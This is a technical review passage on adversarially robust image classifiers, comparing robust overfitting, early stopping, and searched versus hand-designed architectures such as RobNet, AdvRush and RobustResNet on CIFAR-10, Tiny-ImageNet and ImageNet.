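In ordinary training, more epochs rarely hurt test accuracy, so researchers tend to train for as long as they can. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that training this long in adversarial training lowers accuracy on attacked test images. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, after 100 and 150 epochs. Test accuracy under the PGD-10 attack peaked at 56.8% soon after the first drop, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even as the network kept improving on attacked training images.

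Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. They also found it on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and with other training losses. Networks of every width they tried lost accuracy after their peak, though wider networks were still more robust than narrow ones.

The remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the most robust epoch. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images to find that epoch without using the test images. A ResNet-18 variant chosen this way had 53.1% robust accuracy, only slightly below the 53.3% they got by choosing according to test accuracy.

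Weight decay is a poor substitute for early stopping. With the best setting that Rice and colleagues found, the same ResNet-18 variant still ended training at 44.8%. Its best epoch reached 53.6%, so weight decay added at most a few tenths of a point when combined with early stopping. Cutout, which masks part of each training image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images, reduced the late decline but did not remove it. Rice and colleagues ran these tests on ResNet-18, so the results don't show how much a WideResNet gains from tuned weight decay.

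### Do tuned baselines close the gap?

Guo and colleagues trained for 200 epochs. Like Rice and colleagues, they lowered the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. Guo and colleagues don't say which epoch's weights they tested, but their WideResNet-28-10 scored about what Rice and colleagues measured at the end of training, which suggests that they used the last epoch.

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, trained the same architecture with three losses: the original loss of Mądry and colleagues, TRADES, and MART, which gives extra weight to images that the network misclassifies. Training lasted 100 epochs and ended 25 epochs after the first drop in the learning rate, so the network had less time to overfit.

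| WideResNet-28-10 trained by | Loss | Weights tested | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Mądry | not stated | PGD-20 | 47.1% |
| Rice and colleagues | Mądry | last epochs | PGD-10 | 48.6% |
| Rice and colleagues | Mądry | best epoch | PGD-20 | 57.7% |
| Huang and colleagues | Mądry | not stated | PGD-20 | 52.4% |
| Huang and colleagues | TRADES | not stated | PGD-20 | 55.9% |
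| Huang and colleagues | MART | not stated | PGD-20 | 57.7% |

(Rice and colleagues don't name the architecture beside the 48.6%, but the best score from that run matches one they give for WideResNet-28-10.)

The robust accuracy of a single architecture therefore varies by more than ten points, nearly twice RobNet-free's lead over that architecture. With early stopping, WideResNet-28-10 is five points above the 52.74% that Guo and colleagues reported for RobNet-free under PGD-20. Even the early-stopped ResNet-18 variant is about level with RobNet-free, at 53.1% under a slightly weaker attack. The ResNet-18 that Ning and colleagues trained was also close, at 51.9%.

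The ImageNet result has the same problem. Rice and colleagues found that a publicly released network had 37.3% robust accuracy at 4/255, but only 14.5% after they trained it further. The higher figure is level with RobNet-large's, although the training methods differ and the attacks may too.

Early stopping might also help RobNet. If RobNet-free gained eight points too, it would keep its lead. The best evidence on this comes from the larger RobNet-large-v2, which Huang and colleagues retrained alongside WideResNet-28-10. RobNet-large-v2 was 3.4 points ahead under PGD-20 in the original experiment but 3.1 points behind after TRADES training. The new training raised the WideResNet by 8.8 points and RobNet-large-v2 by only 2.3, so most of the apparent architectural advantage came from the training. Nobody seems to have published the same test for RobNet-free.

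Some searched networks may simply overfit more slowly. That would be a small advantage in practice, since early stopping prevents most of the harm from overfitting and requires no search.

The same doubt applies to the other search papers. Ou and colleagues train for 200 epochs and lower the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150, which they describe as the convention. They do not say which checkpoint they evaluate. Feng and colleagues lower the learning rate once, at epoch 100, and the networks in their Tiny-RobustBench trained for 105 epochs. If their main network had the same schedule, it stopped close to the peak that Rice and colleagues describe. Their scores for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 match those of Mok and colleagues, so these baselines may have trained much further past the peak.

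### Few parameters, many operations

Searched cells look very efficient by parameter count, but less so by computation. RobNet-free has half as many parameters as ResNet-18. The two measures differ because a convolution uses each weight at every position of its feature map. A weight in a layer with a 32×32 map takes part in 1,024 multiplications per image, compared with 64 in a layer with an 8×8 map.

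Feng and colleagues list 800 million FLOPs for RobNet-free, 60 million for DenseNet-121 and 38 million for ResNet-18. By those figures, RobNet-free needs 21 times as much computation as ResNet-18, and the searched networks' lead would be due to using far more computation.

However, the FLOP counts in the two hand-designed rows are probably wrong. The paper doesn't explain how they were calculated, but the ResNet-18 figure can be checked by adding up the FLOPs in each layer. Of the two common versions of ResNet-18, the ImageNet version shrinks the image by a factor of four on each side before the first residual block, so a 32×32 image becomes an 8×8 map. The CIFAR version keeps the full resolution at that point. If one multiplication and one addition together count as a single FLOP, the ImageNet version needs about 37 million FLOPs for a CIFAR-10 image, and the CIFAR version needs about 556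 million.

The listed operation count fits the ImageNet version, but that version discards so much detail so early that it would be unlikely to reach the 84% clean accuracy listed in the same row. Most likely, someone trained one version and counted the operations of the other. DenseNet-121 has the same two versions, and its listed count is similarly low. Ou and colleagues also list these numbers for both networks, so any error appears in their paper too.

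With the corrected count, ResNet-18 needs about as much computation as most searched networks. DARTS needs 547 million FLOPs, RACL 569 million and AdvRush 669 million. In the results listed by Ou and colleagues, DARTS beats ResNet-18 by 3.6 points under AutoAttack and AdvRush beats it by 6.1, so the searched networks lead at similar computation and with about a third of the parameters. Robust overfitting may account for much of that lead, given how low the ResNet-18 score is.

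ResNet-18 is also a weak baseline at this budget. About three quarters of its weights are in its last stage, which works on 4×4 feature maps, so it performs only 50 operations per weight, compared with about 140 for both RobNet-free and WideResNet-28-10. A better test of whether search beats human design would compare searched networks with one designed by hand for robustness.

### WRN-34-R and the RobustResNets

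WRN-34-R is a hand-designed network. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* describes a grid search that started from WideResNet-34-10, which has three stages of five residual blocks each, and varied the width and depth of each stage separately. The main finding was that making the last stage smaller improves robustness.

WRN-34-R is more robust than a standard WideResNet of about the same size, though part of the gain comes from extra computation. In tests by Huang and colleagues, it scored 53.23% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 1.3 points above WideResNet-34-12, but it needs twice as many FLOPs (19.1 billion against 9.6 billion). The WideResNet closest to it in computation, WideResNet-46-14, scored 52.63%, 0.6 points below WRN-34-R, with almost twice as many parameters.

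Huang and colleagues went further and redesigned both the proportions of the network and its basic block. For the proportions, they adversarially trained 343 combinations of stage depths and 512 combinations of stage widths. The most robust networks put less of both in the last stage. Averaging over them gave depths in the ratio 2 : 2 : 1 and widths in the ratio 2 : 2.5 : 1. They then varied the balance between total depth and total width at a fixed number of FLOPs, and found that robustness peaked when

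$$\frac{D}{D+W} \approx 0.7$$

where $D$ is the total number of blocks in the three stages and $W$ is the sum of their widening factors. A stage's widening factor is its number of channels relative to a standard width. Their smallest network, RobustResNet-A1, has depths of 14, 14 and 7 and widening factors of 5, 7 and 3, so the fraction is 35/50 = 0.7. WideResNet-28-10 has four blocks and a factor of 10 in every stage, which gives 12/42, or about 0.29. At the same computing budget, the more robust network is much deeper and narrower.

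Huang and colleagues built the new block in steps and measured each one on networks of nearly constant size (262 to 270 million parameters and about 39 billion FLOPs). The usual WideResNet block gave 56.8% accuracy under PGD-20. A bottleneck block, which reduces the number of channels before its 3×3 convolution and restores it afterwards, gave 57.5%. Splitting the convolution into parallel groups did not change accuracy. Connecting groups of channels in sequence, so that each group also receives the output of the one before, raised it to 59.5%.

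The last step was to add squeeze-and-excitation, a component that learns to strengthen some channels and weaken others. The standard version made networks less robust, although it usually helps in ordinary training. Huang and colleagues suspect that it suppresses or amplifies channels too much. Adding an extra skip connection around it raised accuracy to 60.5%.

That 3.7-point difference is some of the best evidence that wiring matters for robustness, because size and computation barely changed and the standard deviations over repeated runs were below 0.3 points. The largest step also added connections inside the block, which fits the idea that denser wiring helps, but it lengthened the path through the block too.

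### A direct contest at five billion FLOPs

Huang and colleagues also enlarged the AdvRush and RACL cells to match the size of WideResNet-28-10, by adding channels and changing how many times the normal cell repeats. They used TRADES to train these networks and RobNet-large-v2, which was already about that size. Each figure is the average of three runs. The first two accuracy columns are for CIFAR-10.

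| Network | Parameters (millions) | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobNet-large-v2 | 33.3 | 52.79% | 47.48% | 23.69% |
| RACL, enlarged | 32.5 | 55.98% | 51.37% | 25.65% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.5 | 55.90% | 51.66% | 25.26% |
| AdvRush, enlarged | 32.6 | 56.99% | 52.90% | 25.27% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 | 58.74% | 54.42% | 26.75% |

Under AutoAttack, AdvRush scores 1.2 points higher than the WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and matches it on CIFAR-100. RACL scores slightly lower than the WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and slightly higher on CIFAR-100. RobNet-large-v2 scores lower on both. Its score also drops by 5.3 points between PGD-20 and AutoAttack, more than any other network's, so the PGD results in its original paper may have overstated its robustness.

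AdvRush's enlarged cell comes within 0.3 points of WRN-34-R while using about a quarter of the computation. But RobustResNet-A1 beats AdvRush's cell by 1.5 points on both datasets, with 40% fewer parameters. The standard deviations for AdvRush were about 0.1 points or less, so variation between final training runs is unlikely to explain the 1.5-point gap.

The comparison puts the searched cells at a disadvantage. The searches optimised them in networks of about four million parameters, and a cell that works well at that size may not be the best at 33 million. RobustResNet-A1 also has tuned stage proportions, whereas the enlarged searched networks keep the standard ones. Huang and colleagues say their scaling rule can apply to any architecture, so stacking AdvRush cells in RobustResNet-A1's proportions would show how much of the 1.5-point gap comes from the cell. The comparison also leaves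 out RobNet-free, the strongest of the RobNets.

Three of the more robust designs use about twice as many FLOPs per parameter as WideResNet-28-10, which uses 142. RobustResNet-A1 uses about 270, and WRN-34-R and ARNAS each use about 280. All three have a smaller last stage than usual, which moves weights to larger feature maps, where each weight is used in more calculations. This pattern has little to do with the choice of operations. People found it by varying widths and depths, whereas most robust searches fix the proportions in advance and search only for a cell.

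The RobustResNets were also only partly designed by hand. Huang and colleagues derived their rules by adversarially training more than 1,200 networks, in effect running a manual grid search over a small, well-chosen space. This took far more computation than any supernet search in the GPU-day comparison, but training every candidate in full avoided the problems of weight sharing. The rules may be partly fitted to CIFAR-10, where the depth and width grids ran, but the 1.5-point lead over WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 suggests that they are useful elsewhere.

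The effect of architecture also depends on the training loss. Under PGD-20, RobustResNet-A1 is 5.2 points more accurate than WideResNet-28-10 after training with the loss of Mądry and colleagues, 2.8 points after TRADES and 1.7 points after MART. Most papers on robust architecture search report results only for the first loss, where the differences between architectures are largest.

RC-NAS, the agent that shrinks WideResNets, appears to beat the RobustResNets. Wang and colleagues report that it scores 57.66% under AutoAttack at five billion FLOPs, 3.2 points above RobustResNet-A1. However, that test probably used adversarial examples made against a network other than the one being tested. The AutoAttack scores of the four WideResNet teachers also match those in Huang and colleagues' paper to two decimal places. Wang and colleagues presumably copied these scores, and different groups may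 have trained the teachers and the students. The agent can also choose the RobustResNet block, so the hand-designed block would deserve part of the credit for any improvement.

### Moving CIFAR-10 cells to larger datasets

Groups rarely search on large datasets. They usually take the cell found on CIFAR-10 and retrain it on the new dataset. Guo and colleagues did this and found that RobNet-free's accuracy under PGD-100 was higher than ResNet-50's by 8.4 points on SVHN, 1.5 on CIFAR-100 and 1.8 on Tiny-ImageNet. They compared it with only two hand-designed networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, although DenseNet-121 and WideResNet-28-10 had done better than either on CIFAR-10.

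Searched networks do not always beat stronger hand-designed ones. On CIFAR-100, Feng and colleagues report that DenseNet-121 reaches 24.55% accuracy under AutoAttack, higher than P-DARTS, RACL, CRoZe and WsrNet. Of the robust search methods they tested on that dataset, only DSRNA and their own produced a network with higher accuracy.

The clearest reversals occur on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and larger images than CIFAR-10. ARNAS beats P-DARTS by 4.6 points under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny-ImageNet, Ou and colleagues report accuracies under the same attack of 24.83% for WideResNet-34-12, 22.74% for P-DARTS and 21.49% for ARNAS. They still conclude that ARNAS disproves the belief that searched networks transfer badly to harder tasks, citing its 50.00% accuracy under FGSM. But ARNAS's accuracy falls by only four points under this one-step attack and by 33 under twenty steps,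 which suggests that the single gradient step pointed in a useless direction and that the FGSM result is weak evidence of robustness.

The network of Feng and colleagues shows the same pattern, with 32.81% under FGSM and 15.72% under PGD-20 on Tiny-ImageNet. Under PGD-20, it beats DenseNet-121 by 2.3 points on CIFAR-10 but trails it by 3.4 on Tiny-ImageNet. Other searched cells beat DenseNet-121's 19.11% under PGD-20 on Tiny-ImageNet, with DSRNA reaching 24.32% and RobNet-free 23.85%.

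On ImageNet, the rankings change again:

| Network | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 43.22% | 7.91% |
| DenseNet-121 | 47.46% | 3.72% |
| DSRNA | 44.87% | 6.47% |
| RACL | 48.59% | 8.99% |
| Network of Feng and colleagues | 49.97% | 10.38% |

DSRNA scores above ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 but below it on ImageNet. DenseNet-121 scores four points above ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and four points below it on ImageNet. These networks had only 30 epochs of a fast form of adversarial training, because the full version would take thousands of GPU-days. The ranking may therefore partly reflect how quickly each network learns. ResNet-18, the strongest hand-designed network in this comparison, has 47% clean accuracy. Comparing searched cells with something like a RobustResNet on ImageNet would be much more informative.

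The SVHN figures are hard to use because they conflict. For RobNet-free, Feng and colleagues report 85.30% accuracy under PGD-20, while Guo and colleagues report 55.59% under PGD-100. Eighty more attack steps don't normally lower accuracy by 30 points. The best SVHN result at 8/255 from Rice and colleagues was 61.0%, which is much closer to the lower figure.

### Leaderboards, extra data and scale

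No searched cell was in the top seven of the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 on 20 December 2022. RobustResNet-A1 ranked seventh, with 63.70% under AutoAttack. According to Huang and colleagues, the six entries above it all used WideResNet-70-16 or WideResNet-106-16, which have at least 250 million more parameters. This ranking doesn't settle whether searched or hand-designed networks are more robust. It is almost four years old, too old to show today's leaders on CIFAR-10, and it doesn't cover ImageNet.

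A leaderboard also ranks complete systems, and the architecture is only one part of each. RobustResNet-A1 was trained with 500,000 additional images for its leaderboard score. With plain TRADES training and no additional images, it scored 54.42%, nine points lower. Some of that difference comes from the longer training schedule and averaged weights used for the higher score. Rice and colleagues measured the effect of additional data more cleanly. Adding 500,000 images, labelled by another classifier, raised the best robust accuracy of their ResNet-18 variant from 53.3% to 59.8%. That 6.5-point gain is more than four times RobustResNet-A1's lead over the AdvRush cell.

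The training method also matters. Huang and colleagues list four published results for WideResNet-28-10 trained with the same extra images, ranging from 59.53% to 62.80%. RobustResNet-A1 is only 0.9 points above the best of them.

Scale has a smaller effect when the training is otherwise unchanged. With TRADES training, going from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16 multiplies the number of parameters by seven and adds 1.1 points of accuracy under AutoAttack. Larger networks may make better use of extra data, and even one point can change a network's rank near the top of a leaderboard. Most groups that search for robust cells test networks of two to six million parameters without extra data, so their networks would likely be absent from the top places even if the cells were excellent.

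Ou and colleagues had the same difficulty when they compared ARNAS with WRN-34-R by attacking each network with adversarial examples made on the other. WRN-34-R classified 77.1% of the examples correctly and ARNAS 70.0%, but WRN-34-R had trained with 500,000 extra images and has 15 times as many parameters.
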